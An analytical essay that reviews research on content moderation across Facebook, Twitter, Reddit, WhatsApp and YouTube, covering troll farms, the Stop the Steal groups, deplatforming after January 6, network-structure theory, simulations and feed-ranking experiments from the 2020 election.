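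According to EurekAlert!'s release on the paper, Facebook curbed the impact of flagged stories once fact-checkers had debunked them. Some of the low exposure may therefore be due to enforcement, and without it the ratio would have been smaller, so the ratio doesn't show that fact-checking was useless. "Unflagged" also means only that no fact-checker had marked a story, and some unflagged stories may have been false.

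The paper is better evidence about the scope of Facebook's rules than about its architecture, because the calculation takes each story's views as given and doesn't separate people who followed a newspaper from people who saw a friend's reshare. But it does show a limit on what a rule could achieve. To catch the doctor story, Facebook would have had to ban an accurate newspaper report about a death that federal health officials were investigating. It could more plausibly have limited how widely the story spread or shown the risk in context.

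### Recommendations to join extremist groups

Outsiders know what Facebook learned about its own growth features mainly from leaks, and they cannot check the underlying data. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020), a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a sociologist at Facebook. Lee had found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups. Most of these groups were private or secret, so few non-members would have seen the posts and reported them. Her presentation also included the most widely quoted figure about these features, that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools", mostly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover".

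If the 64% figure is right, Facebook was recruiting for groups whose content its moderators might have been deleting. The figure doesn't show that the tools favoured extremism, because recommendations may have brought in the same share of people who joined gardening groups, and the leaked material gives no such comparison. It also doesn't show how much smaller the extremist groups would have been without recommendations. Some members would have found them by searching, while others who joined through a recommendation presumably invited friends, who count among the other 36%. The figure may cover only Germany, though other employees told Horwitz and Seetharaman that the problem was not unique to Germany.

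Facebook declined to explain how it had dealt with the problem. A spokeswoman said, "We've learned a lot since 2016 and are not the same company today", and pointed to its integrity team and stronger policies. In early 2020 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company tried not to recommend groups that broke its rules or were polarising. After the Capitol riot, Facebook cancelled plans to resume recommending groups about civic issues or health, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted by Election Law Blog.

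In the same article, Horwitz and Seetharaman describe a dispute over resharing. Facebook's ranking gave more influence to a user who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 items than to one who did so on 15, and the most active accounts were far more partisan than average. In 2017 the newsfeed integrity team proposed "Sparing Sharing", which would reduce the spread of content that hyperactive users disproportionately favoured. Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief, objected. People familiar with the discussion said he asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop that shared heavily to sell cookies. Kaplan told the newspaper he did not remember the example but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followers. Zuckerberg approved the change with its weighting cut by 80%.

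In 2018, managers told newsfeed staff that Facebook would not suppress hostile content about groups of people unless it specifically broke the rules. The worry behind this decision was reasonable, but leaving the ranking alone also allowed harm that no content rule would address.

### Troll-farm pages in the feeds of people who did not follow them

In October 2019 Jeff Allen, then a data scientist at Facebook, wrote an internal report on troll farms, which are organised groups that post provocative material to build large audiences. MIT Technology Review published the findings in *Troll farms reached 140 million Americans a month on Facebook before 2020 election* (2021) after a former employee gave it the report. The farms' content was reaching 140 million American users a month, and 75% of those users had never followed any of the pages. About 15,000 pages with mostly American audiences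 operated from Kosovo and Macedonia, according to figures from the article that the Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2021) reproduced. Troll farms ran all 15 of the most popular pages aimed at Christian Americans and 10 of the top 15 aimed at Black Americans.

Troll farms got this reach by using ordinary features. Facebook ranked posts by how much engagement it expected them to get. The University of Sydney explained in its summary of the report that when someone commented on or reshared a troll farm's post, it could appear in their friends' feeds. Operators could also publish the same article on several pages. *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation* (Hao, 2021) found that this could as much as double the number of people who clicked on the article, and that Facebook's design did little to penalise the practice.

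Jeff Allen concluded that "it is our platform that is choosing" to give the farms their enormous reach. The 75% figure supports this only partly, because it includes people who didn't follow the page but saw a post when a cousin reshared it, and the cousin did some of the choosing. Monthly reach also counts someone who scrolled past one post the same as someone who read fifty, so the 140 million people may have seen little of this material.

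People also disagree about how harmful the pages were. David Agranovich, who directed Facebook's work on disrupting global threats, replied that they were "financially motivated spammers, not overt influence ops". He was probably right about the motive. Hao countered that this distinction matters less than it seems, because a spammer chasing clicks will post political outrage when it makes money, and can sell a large page to someone with a political aim. The best support for Hao's argument comes from Myanmar, where the research firm Graphika analysed pages and groups that Facebook had removed in October 2020. They mostly posted celebrity gossip, but spread anti-Muslim rhetoric and COVID-19 misinformation during crises. A moderator who checked such a page between crises would have found little to remove.

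Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne said that the company was already investigating the problem when Jeff Allen wrote his report, and that it had since taken "aggressive enforcement actions" against inauthentic groups and introduced penalties for pages that are run from one country but pose as local to another. The magazine still found five of the pages named in the 2019 report active in 2021. That looks partly like a failure to enforce. But Hao also found that when clickbait operators' pages lost access to Facebook's advertising payments, the operators started new ones. This was easy as long as a new page could reach people who had never chosen to follow it. Allen proposed ranking pages partly by whether other reputable pages cited them, as Google does with websites. A new page full of copied posts would then start with little reach, whoever ran it.

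### How the Stop the Steal groups grew

The first Stop the Steal group on Facebook appeared on election night in November 2020. Facebook soon disabled it because of hate and incitement to violence in the comments, and new groups replaced it. An internal task force reviewed what happened next, and BuzzFeed News published the leaked review in full in 2021. Frances Haugen's lawyers later disclosed the same document to the US securities regulator and Congress, according to CNN.

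The task force wrote that Facebook had examined each group and page separately, and could take one down only after it passed a threshold of violations. Posts and comments were hard to act on because "they individually tended not to violate". But the groups as a whole contained considerably more hate and incitement than the average civic group, and at their peak they made up almost all of Facebook's fastest-growing groups. Facebook's rules on coordinated behaviour didn't help much either. BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20* reported that the company had concentrated on fake accounts, and that most of the people running these groups were real.

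Of the people who joined, 67% came through an invitation. Just 0.3% of inviters sent 30% of the invitations, and each of these "super-inviters" had invited more than 500 people. The largest group had 137 of them, 88 of whom also administered other Stop the Steal groups. They could therefore fill a replacement soon after Facebook disabled a group.

Facebook had already seen super-inviters build groups opposed to COVID-19 quarantines, and had capped invitations at 100 per person per day. While the Stop the Steal groups were growing, it added a limit of 30 an hour for some people inviting new friends to new groups. The task force found these limits "effective only to a certain extent". Someone who kept to 100 invitations a day could still invite 500 people in five days.

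Stricter caps would have helped, but probably less than the figures for super-inviters suggest. If people accepted super-inviters' invitations as often as anyone else's, super-inviters accounted for 30% of the 67% of joins that came from invitations, or about a fifth of all joins. The true share may have been lower, because most super-inviters in the largest group had more than half of their friend requests rejected. A third of members joined without an invitation, and 82% of inviters had invited fewer than ten people each. Many people wanted to join, and the task force warned against discounting this organic growth.

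Facebook publicly responded mostly by discussing how the document had leaked. A spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that the authors had mistakenly shared it too widely and never meant it as a final document for the whole company. A month before the leak, Zuckerberg had told Congress that Facebook had "made our services inhospitable to those who might do harm".

Facebook responded differently to the next movement, when some of Trump's supporters promoted a new "Patriot Party" after the riot. It removed Patriot Party groups, restricted features in groups that people joined in large numbers after a removal, and temporarily limited super-inviters and very frequent posters. Documents reported in Fox Business' *Facebook increasingly suppresses political movements it deems dangerous* show that it also reduced the groups' visibility and made the party's content harder to share. The movement never grew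 as large as Stop the Steal. Only 1.1% of members of the Stop the Steal groups Facebook had acted against joined a Patriot Party group that it also acted against.

The task force gave much of the credit to these measures, but it was judging its own company's work and had no comparison group. By then Facebook had banned Trump, and the Patriot Party was competing with Stop the Steal for the same supporters. The Patriot Party may simply have been less popular. Facebook removed groups and restricted features at about the same time, so the leaked figures cannot show which had more effect.

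## Why might the same rules work on one platform and fail on another?

The study of Facebook's vaccine policy covered only one architecture, so it couldn't show whether the same removals would have worked better on a platform with a different structure. The engineering theory behind the study's explanation ranks structures by how many paths they offer, which implies that Twitter (now X) should be harder to moderate than Facebook, and Reddit easier than either. The evidence from Twitter is compatible with this but doesn't test the theory very directly.

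### Counting the paths

The theory began with Joel Moses, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who argued that a system's structure affects how easily it adapts to change. In *Flexibility, Complexity, and Controllability in Large Scale Systems*, Broniatowski and Moses (2014) represent a system as nodes joined by links that carry something, such as orders in a company or calls in a telephone network. They measure flexibility by counting the paths from the top of the system to the bottom.

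Suppose one person posts a claim, two intermediaries can pass it on, and four people might read it. What a moderator achieves by removing an intermediary depends on the links among the seven:

- In a tree, each reader has only one source, so each intermediary serves two readers. There are four paths. Removing an intermediary leaves two, and two readers can no longer see the claim.
- In a layered hierarchy, a reader can have several sources. If all four readers follow both intermediaries, there are eight paths. Removing an intermediary leaves four, one for each reader, so the moderator has to remove both to cut anyone off.
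- A network has no levels. Imagine the seven people in a circle, each linked to the two nearest on either side. The moderator would have to remove four people to separate the poster from even the most distant person.
- In a complete graph, everyone has a link to everyone else. The poster has 1,304 routes to the four readers that pass through nobody twice, and 260 after the moderator removes an intermediary. No number of such removals will cut off a reader, because the poster reaches each of them directly.

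The complete graph loses the largest share of its paths, but that doesn't help the moderator, because each reader needs only one path. The differences in path count also grow quickly with network size. A tree never has more paths than nodes. In a layered hierarchy, the number of paths grows geometrically with the number of layers. In a grid where each of n nodes has four neighbours, the number is on the order of 4^n, and in a complete graph it grows as fast as n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1).

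Several of the researchers who had studied Facebook applied this ranking to social media in *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025). Reddit is closest to a tree, because posts stay mostly within the community where someone submitted them. Facebook is a layered hierarchy. Twitter is a network, because any account can retweet any other. The researchers therefore predicted that, all else being equal, removing content would work less well on Twitter than on Facebook. Newer services that copy Twitter's structure, such as Bluesky and Mastodon, should have the same problem.

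Moses's ranking depends on what the links in a network represent. *Flexibility Multipliers* (2016) tested measures of this kind on two sorts of network. The measures followed Moses's order when the links represented the flow of control, but reversed it when the links represented dependencies between parts. A retweet isn't obviously a flow of control, so the ranking may not apply to retweet networks.

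Broniatowski and Moses also define controllability as the number of paths divided by one plus the number of loops. Neither the tree nor the layered hierarchy above has loops, so the tree scores 4 and the layered hierarchy scores 8, even though a moderator would find the layered hierarchy harder to control. The formula treats more paths as more control, which makes sense for a manager who wants orders to reach the bottom of a company but not for a moderator who wants to stop something from getting there.

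The example also assumes that the moderator removes an intermediary. If the moderator removes the original poster before anyone copies the claim, it stops spreading in all four structures. Flexibility matters only when other people already have the material or can easily produce more of it, as they usually can with vaccine misinformation.

### Twitter's removal of 70,000 accounts

Moderation can work even on a social network. Two days after the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, Twitter suspended President Trump and began removing some 70,000 other accounts. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) found in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* that misinformation then fell, both from the removed accounts and from people who had followed them.

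The researchers used a panel of Twitter users matched to American voter records, which kept out bots and foreign accounts. They measured misinformation by counting links to websites known for it. Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation* reports that Twitter removed 1,361 of the panel's 599,686 people, or about one in 440, and that those people had posted 4.35% of the content and 24.13% of the misinformation. Removing them would have cut the panel's misinformation by about a quarter even if nobody else had changed their behaviour.

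Other people did change, though. About 26% of the remaining users had followed at least one removed account, and these followers tended to retweet less misinformation afterward. Many prolific sharers whom Twitter had not removed also left. The number of people in the panel who shared QAnon material fell from some 650 to about 200 in two weeks, according to *Study shows banning false information traffickers online can improve public discourse* (2024), a release from the University of California, Riverside. The number of "super sharers", the most active 0.1%, fell by more than half.

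Some of the fall among followers occurred because nobody can retweet an account that no longer exists. The fall is still hard to explain with the theory, since Twitter's structure let these followers find the same links elsewhere and share them, but many apparently didn't in the weeks after the removal.

McCabe and colleagues could not estimate how much of the decline was due to Twitter, because the riot happened at almost the same time. Some people may have stopped posting about a stolen election because the violence shocked them, or because Joe Biden took office two weeks later. Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol*, note that misinformation had also dropped immediately after the 2016 election, whereas in 2020 it stayed high until the riot. Manoel Ribeiro, who studies content moderation, told them that an increase on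 services such as Telegram and Gab might also have offset the decline on Twitter. The data end in February 2021, so they can't show whether the effect lasted.

### Vaccine tweets over the next two years

The 2025 study covered a much longer period on Twitter, from February 2020 to December 2022. The researchers collected more than 400 million tweets about COVID-19 vaccines from over 6.7 million accounts. They linked accounts that had retweeted one another and used a clustering program to divide them into 25 communities, six of which were sceptical of vaccines. Retweets closely connected these six to communities on the American political right, so a sceptical post had many routes out of the community where it began.

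Twitter began removing vaccine misinformation in December 2020, and in March 2021 it added a "five strikes" rule that ended in a permanent ban for repeat offenders. It stopped enforcing both policies on November 23, 2022. The Twitter study used the same forecasting method as the Facebook study, with similar provaccine communities for comparison.

The policy worked against its most obvious targets. One community contained the most prominent American sceptics, including half of the "Disinformation Dozen", 12 people whom a campaign group had named as leading sources of vaccine misinformation. The odds that a tweet came from this community fell to 0.33 times the forecast (0.28 to 0.38) in the first phase and were 0.78 times the forecast (0.75 to 0.82) in the second. For the community that included Trump's account, the odds fell to 0.14 times the forecast after the January removals.

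Most of the communities around them grew. The table gives the estimated change in the odds that a tweet came from each community during the five-strikes phase.

| Community | Change in odds |
|---|---|
| Prominent US sceptics | 0.78 |
| Sceptical news sources | 1.56 |
| Anti-globalists | 2.99 |
| Sceptical doctors | 4.93 |
| Canadian sceptics | 5.31 |
| US right-wing leaders (including Trump) | 0.36 |
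| US right-wing commentators | 2.74 |
| US right-wing influencers | 3.58 |

Together, the sceptical communities went from roughly 25% of sampled tweets before the policy to roughly 60% by the end of 2022.

That increase is less alarming than it looks, because it is in the sceptical share of the sampled vaccine tweets, not in the number of sceptical tweets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people posted 100 vaccine tweets a day in 2020, 25 of them sceptical. By late 2022 most supporters have had their shots and moved on, and people post only 25 a day, 15 of them sceptical. The sceptical share has risen from 25% to 60%, but the number of sceptical tweets has fallen by 40%. The odds in the table have the same weakness.

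Other measures don't have this weakness. Sceptical tweets went from getting about one retweet per 500 followers to about one per 200, and this rate also rose relative to provaccine communities. Even the prominent sceptics, who were tweeting proportionally less, got 1.40 times as many retweets per follower as forecast in the second phase (1.37 to 1.43). The websites they linked to became less reliable, by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results are better evidence that the policy fell short, although an average over the remaining tweets can rise just because less popular accounts have stopped posting.

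### How both findings can be true

The two studies agree about the accounts Twitter removed and mostly agree about the first few weeks. In the ten weeks before the five-strikes rule, sceptical news sources and anti-globalists also tweeted proportionally less than forecast, and several sceptical communities linked to better websites. McCabe and colleagues stopped collecting data around the time these gains began to reverse.

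The two studies also counted different things. McCabe and colleagues counted links to unreliable websites, on any subject, that American voters shared at the end of a disputed election. The later study counted vaccine tweets from anyone in the world, including organisations and bots. A ban could easily have reduced talk of election fraud in January 2021 without affecting vaccine scepticism among Canadians in 2022.

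The remaining disagreement is about people close to the removed accounts. McCabe and colleagues found that followers shared less misinformation, while the later study found right-wing influencers and commentators gaining ground. Timing could explain the difference if followers lost their usual sources in January and found new ones over the following year, as the theory would predict. But neither study tracked individuals across both periods.

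Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, did follow individuals, and their long-run result points the other way. They tracked 1,778 ordinary Twitter accounts from January 2020 to January 2022, estimated each user's politics from the news sites they linked to, and compared them with similar accounts on Reddit. Right after the removals, the Twitter users' links became more extreme, by about the distance between the *Washington Post* and *HuffPost*. Over the next year they drifted back towards the centre, while the Reddit accounts showed no such trend. The study measures partisanship, not misinformation, and some of the drift may reflect the departure of conservatives, who were less likely to still be active at the end. Still, the result makes it less plausible that the removals radicalised Twitter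 as a whole in a lasting way.

### Why the researchers avoided causal language

The 2025 study describes its results in deliberately "non-causal" terms. Its method isolates the policy's effect only if other events affected sceptics and supporters equally, and the vaccine rollout, the riot and the January removals all came within a few weeks of the policy's start.

They still argued that a rise in misinformation would be clear evidence that the policy had failed to reduce it. This doesn't quite follow. If sceptical tweeting doubled under the policy but would have tripled without it, the policy worked. The researchers considered this and found it implausible, since some other event would have had to coincide with the policy, affect only the sceptics, outweigh any benefit and last for most of two years.

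Vaccine mandates seem to meet most of those conditions. During 2021 many governments and employers began requiring vaccination, which gave sceptics much more to be angry about than it gave supporters, and the requirements often stayed in place well into 2022. The mandates didn't have to begin on the same day as the policy to affect the results, because the study averages over a phase of nearly 21 months. The largest increase in the table is among Canadians, and in early 2022 Canadian truck drivers and their supporters occupied central Ottawa for weeks to protest against vaccine mandates. Mandates would also explain why sceptics talked more about civil liberties, which the researchers tentatively attribute to a backlash against moderation.

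A second method doesn't depend on the two camps responding equally. It uses Twitter's monthly counts of suspended accounts and deleted tweets to check whether more enforcement in one month went with less misinformation in the next. The results were largely the same as before, and suspending accounts looked no more effective than deleting tweets. But a platform suspends more accounts when there is more misinformation, which can make enforcement look useless or harmful. Using the previous month's enforcement and controlling for the previous month's outcome reduces this problem, but a controversy that lasts several months could still cause it.

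### Is Twitter harder to moderate than Facebook?

In George Washington University's *New Study* (2025), Broniatowski said that information is hard to contain on Twitter because of how the platform is built, not only because of bad actors or faulty algorithms.

The evidence that Twitter's policy disappointed is stronger than the evidence that it did worse than Facebook's. As the researchers noted, the results for prominent American sceptics on Twitter were much like Facebook's, with less content but no lasting fall in the attention it drew. Twitter looks worse mainly because of the communities around those sceptics, and the Facebook study had no equivalent because it covered only pages and groups devoted to vaccines. If the researchers had studied only Twitter's prominent sceptics, they might have judged the two platforms about equally hard to moderate.

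The studies also measured different outcomes. The Facebook study counted posts and total engagement, while the Twitter study used shares of tweets and retweets per follower, so their results can't show which policy did worse. The two companies enforced different rules with different staff, too. Comparisons with Reddit, where moderation seems to have worked better, have a similar problem. Reddit's structure is more like a tree, but it also has volunteer moderators in every community, and they may matter more than the structure.

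### A simulation of four architectures

A computer model can vary a platform's architecture while holding constant the other differences between real platforms. In *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026), Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues simulated a tree, a layered hierarchy, a network and a complete graph, which they named after Reddit, Facebook, Twitter and TikTok, respectively. The complete graph is named after TikTok because TikTok's feed can show anyone's video to anyone.

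Each version had about 10,000 users. At each of 10,000 steps, the program picked a random user, who might post a message or else reshare or like one from a feed of ten. Every message had a random quality score between −1 (misleading) and +1 (informative), and users reshared only messages above their own quality threshold. The researchers ran each architecture ten times with newest messages ranked first and ten times with the most reshared ranked first.

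| Version | Average quality seen, newest first | Average quality seen, most reshared first | Messages anyone saw, newest first | Messages anyone saw, most reshared first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit (tree) | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Facebook (layered) | 0.409 | 0.481 | 8.8% | 5.0% |
| Twitter (network) | 0.423 | 0.482 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| TikTok (complete) | 0.382 | 0.032 | 16.9% | 0.2% |

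The ranking rule made no difference on the tree but a huge difference on the complete graph, where the earliest messages filled everyone's feed, collected reshares and kept out later ones. The winning messages were random rather than consistently bad. Average quality ranged from −0.243 to +0.439 across the ten runs, and picking messages at random would give 0.

The model does not include moderation, such as deleting messages or banning users, so it cannot show that removal works worse on a network than on a layered hierarchy. It supports a related claim, that a ranking rule has more influence where the structure constrains it less, but this is evidence for the theory of moderation only if the same property governs both ranking and moderation. The simulated Facebook and Twitter, the most relevant comparison here, barely differed. Saeed and colleagues suggest that the simulation was too small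 for the gap to appear.

The platforms are also heavily idealised. The simulated Reddit had 10,000 users but only 2,000 community memberships, so at least 8,000 users belonged to no community and had nothing to read. No message was seen by more than five people. Ranking could hardly matter when almost nobody had posts to rank, so the result may have more to do with the site being nearly empty than with trees. The simulated Twitter had about 2.3 million links, so the comparison changes the number of connections as well as their shape. The benefit of popularity ranking on Facebook and Twitter depends on the assumption that people reshare only what meets their standard of quality, and the success of troll farms on Facebook suggests that many people don't.

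The result for the complete graph could count against the prediction about moderation. Each run produced about 4,500 messages, and under popularity ranking only about nine were ever seen. A moderator who reviewed those nine would have covered everything anyone saw, which is much less work than reviewing thousands of posts across Facebook groups. Saeed and colleagues expect that another message would replace each one removed, though they did not simulate this. If so, the moderator would have to keep checking whatever was at the top.

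## What happened when platforms changed the design instead of the rules?

If a platform's structure lets harm get around its rules, changing the structure should reduce the harm. WhatsApp limited message forwarding, YouTube stopped recommending some videos, and Facebook showed some posts to fewer people. These changes generally reduced how much of the targeted material people saw or passed on. There is much less evidence that they reduced the total amount of it for long, and the largest experiments found no measurable effect on what people believed.

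### WhatsApp's limit on forwarding

WhatsApp encrypts messages, so it cannot moderate them as Facebook moderates posts. After rumours and misinformation campaigns spread on the app during elections in Brazil and India, the company restricted forwarding. Users could originally forward a message to 256 people or groups at once. WhatsApp cut this to 20 and later to five. Groups held up to 256 people, so forwarding a message once could reach about 65,500 people under the original limit and 1,280 under the limit of five.

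De Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) modelled the effect in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*. They collected images from 6,470 public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia and linked groups that had a member in common. They then simulated a message spreading through this network like a disease. People became "exposed" when the message appeared in one of their groups and "infected" when they shared it. The forwarding limit capped how many groups an infected person could send it to.

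A limit of five slowed the message by up to two orders of magnitude compared with the limit of 256. A highly shareable message still reached the whole network, so the researchers concluded that the limit could delay such content but not block it.

That conclusion depends partly on the basic model's assumption that nobody loses interest. Under that assumption, a message that keeps moving eventually reaches everyone, and a limit can only delay it. Real messages die out, and 80% of the images that appeared in at least two groups lasted no more than two days. If a limit makes a message spread ten times more slowly and people stop sharing it after two days, many people will never see it. The researchers also simulated messages that expire, but they reported those results only for the limit of five, so the results don't show how many people the lower limit kept from seeing a message.

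The benefit probably varies by country. With the limit at five and delays drawn from real posts, a simulated message in the Indian network reached 60% of users within 200 minutes. In Indonesia it took more than two weeks to reach 80% of users. The Indian data contained more automated, spam-like posting, and a cap on each forward does little against software that can forward again immediately. The study covered only public groups, although most WhatsApp conversations are private, and it did not compare real sharing before and after the change.

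### YouTube's change to recommendations

On January 25, 2019, YouTube announced that it would stop recommending "borderline content" and videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. The videos stayed up, and anyone with a link could watch them. Videos from the Alternative Influence Network, a set of politically extreme channels, fell from 7.8% of sampled recommendations in early February to 0.4% in the second half of the month.

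Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2021), in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, examined whether people also shared such videos less on other platforms. They searched about 827 million tweets and 79 million Reddit submissions from October 2018 to May 2019 for YouTube links. The table shows each kind of video as a share of those links, before and after the announcement.

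| Videos | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy videos | 0.182% → 0.144% | 0.148% → 0.087% |
| All videos from conspiracy-oriented channels | 0.206% → 0.266% | 0.191% → 0.201% |
| AIN channels | 0.134% → 0.127% | 0.341% → 0.276% |
| Mainstream news | 0.210% → 0.307% | 0.441% → 0.526% |

The researchers then ran an interrupted time series analysis that controlled for the total number of YouTube links and the previous day's sharing. After the announcement, sharing of conspiracy videos fell by about 0.7% a day on both sites, and sharing of AIN videos fell by about 0.3% a day. Sharing of videos from conspiracy-oriented channels showed no such decline, and on Reddit it rose by about 16%.

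Buntain and colleagues suggested two reasons for the rise. The channels may have made tamer videos to suit YouTube's guidelines, or YouTube may have filled the vacant recommendation slots with other videos from the same channels. The rise may also be less worrying than it looks, because these are shares of a shrinking total. The proportion of posts that linked to YouTube at all fell by 34% on Twitter and 11% on Reddit. As a share of all posts, links to the conspiracy-oriented channels therefore fell by roughly 15% and 7%. (Much of the drop on Twitter came from YouTube ending a feature that automatically tweeted new uploads.)

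The fall in sharing of conspiracy videos is also open to doubt. Another team had made the list by running a classifier on the videos that YouTube recommended most often between October 2018 and February 2020. A new conspiracy video that YouTube never recommended would not be on the list, so links to it would not count. Sharing of listed videos could then fall even if people shared as many conspiracy videos as before. The AIN list doesn't have this problem, but sharing of those videos did not visibly drop until mid-May, three months after YouTube had almost stopped recommending them.

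The study gives some evidence that recommendations affect sharing on other sites, but it did not measure views, so it can't show how much less people watched.

### Facebook's penalty for repeat offenders

Facebook's downranking of antivaccine pages in 2019 had no clear benefit, but there is better evidence on its general penalty for misinformation. The penalty reduces how many people see posts from pages, groups and websites that repeatedly share claims Facebook's fact-checkers have rated false. A Facebook employee told a journalist that two strikes in 90 days could trigger it. The company began applying it widely to groups in February 2021.

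*Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites* compared engagement per post or article inside and outside the periods when the penalty should have applied.

| Sample | Median change in engagement per post or article |
|---|---|
| 138 groups with two or more strikes | −31% |
| Groups whose administrators said they had received the penalty | −16% |
| 275 websites with widely shared false articles | −41% |
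| 168 websites from a second fact-checking list | −47% |

The study had no access to Facebook's strike records, so it must have misdated some penalties, which would tend to make the effect look smaller than it was.

Total engagement with the offending groups showed no trend during 2021. Total engagement with the websites fell after mid-2020, but it also fell on Twitter, which had no similar penalty. The groups did not clearly change their behaviour either. Their median output went from 14.4 to 11.9 posts a day, which was not a significant change, and about 10% of their links led to unreliable sites both before and after the penalty.

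The flat total for groups is weak evidence that the policy failed, because Facebook applied it for most of 2021 and the study had no comparison with similar groups that were not subject to it. But groups could easily escape the penalty. Facebook told administrators that deleting a false post could help restore their group's distribution, and posts spread so quickly that an administrator could delete one after it had already reached most of its audience.

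A randomised experiment gives stronger evidence that ranking affects what people choose. *It's the Algorithm* tested several measures on more than 463,000 pages of DuckDuckGo search results for queries about Russia or Ukraine. The results included Russian state-affiliated sites with a record of publishing false information. Moving those sites down by an average of about eight places cut their click rate from 5.84% to 2.90%. Panels with accurate information about the war had no significant effect on those clicks. DuckDuckGo doesn't track individuals, so the experiment could not show whether people reached the same sites another way.

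### The 2020 election experiments

Meta and a team of outside academics tested larger changes on Facebook and Instagram from September 24 to December 23, 2020. They randomly altered the feeds of consenting American users and surveyed them about politics.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) tested replacing the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first, in a study of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. On Facebook, the chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* attributed the increase to Facebook's practice of downranking repeat sharers of misinformation, a penalty the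 chronological feed would have removed.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds (*Reshares on social media amplify political news*, 2023). These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on partisan news less often. They also knew less about current events. Guess, the lead author, explained in Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) that more reshared content came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

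Neither change had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment that cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. It also found no effect on eight measures of attitudes, including belief in false claims.

The most direct test appeared in July 2026, although it used data from the same election. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that cut exposure to repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70% for more than 15,000 users over three months. AdNews reported that the cut had no measurable effect on belief in false claims, trust in the mainstream media or polarisation, even among people who had previously seen the most misinformation.

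These results rule out large, quick effects on individuals, but not slow ones. The estimates of polarisation in the three 2023 papers were uncertain by about 0.03 standard deviations in either direction. Americans' hostility towards the opposing party has grown by about 1.1 standard deviations in 40 years, or nearly 0.03 a year. The researchers surveyed participants about six weeks into the experiments on average, so a design change could have undone most of a year's growth by then without being detected.

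The experiments also changed only the participants' own feeds. Their friends still had ranked feeds and reshared posts, and publishers still wrote for an audience that shared things. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what everyone posts. Clementson does not measure this effect, but it matters most here, and hiding reshares from a few thousand people does not test it the way removing the share button for everyone on Facebook would.

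A 2023 experiment on X did find an effect on attitudes. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues studied 4,965 active American users without the company's involvement. According to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, the ranked feed's effects on political views persisted after people returned to a chronological one. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* reported that the researchers suspect this explains Meta's results. If early exposure to a ranked feed has a lasting effect on people's views, switching the ranking off later would seem to do nothing. Design changes might then help new users more than existing ones.

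### The dispute over Facebook's emergency changes

Facebook changed its ranked feed during an experiment that used the feed as the control. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, some of which made untrustworthy news less visible. The original paper on the experiment did not report these changes. Using a separate Facebook dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% between the election and early March 2021.

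They argued that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking reduces misinformation. During the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The emergency changes may explain a considerable part of that gap.

The emergency changes probably don't explain the whole gap between the ranked and chronological feeds. Suppose the ordinary ranked feed would have shown 100 untrustworthy items and the changes reduced this to 76. If 76 is 40.9% below the chronological feed, the chronological feed showed about 129, so the ordinary ranked feed would still have shown 22% fewer. To account for the whole gap, the changes would have had to cut untrustworthy content by about 41%, rather than 24%. The true gap between the ordinary ranked feed and the chronological feed may have been larger than 22%, because the changes affected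 only a little over half of the experiment. But Bagchi and colleagues noted that a surge in election misinformation could have hidden part of the changes' effect. These figures are rough, since the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

The dispute matters less for the finding about beliefs. The emergency changes presumably widened the difference in untrustworthy content between the two groups, but this still had no detectable effect on attitudes.

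According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, the original researchers replied that their conclusions stood and that they had compared the chronological feed only with the ranking in use at the time. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. But the public still doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did, which makes it hard to interpret any experiment that relies on a company's own feed. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes using open networks such as Bluesky, where outside researchers can alter the recommendation system themselves.

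### Exposure, demand and belief

A design change can reduce how much harmful material people come across, reduce how much of it they want, or change what they believe. Most of the evidence concerns the first effect. Forwarding limits, downranking and the removal of reshares all make the material harder to come across, but they don't give people a reason to stop wanting it.

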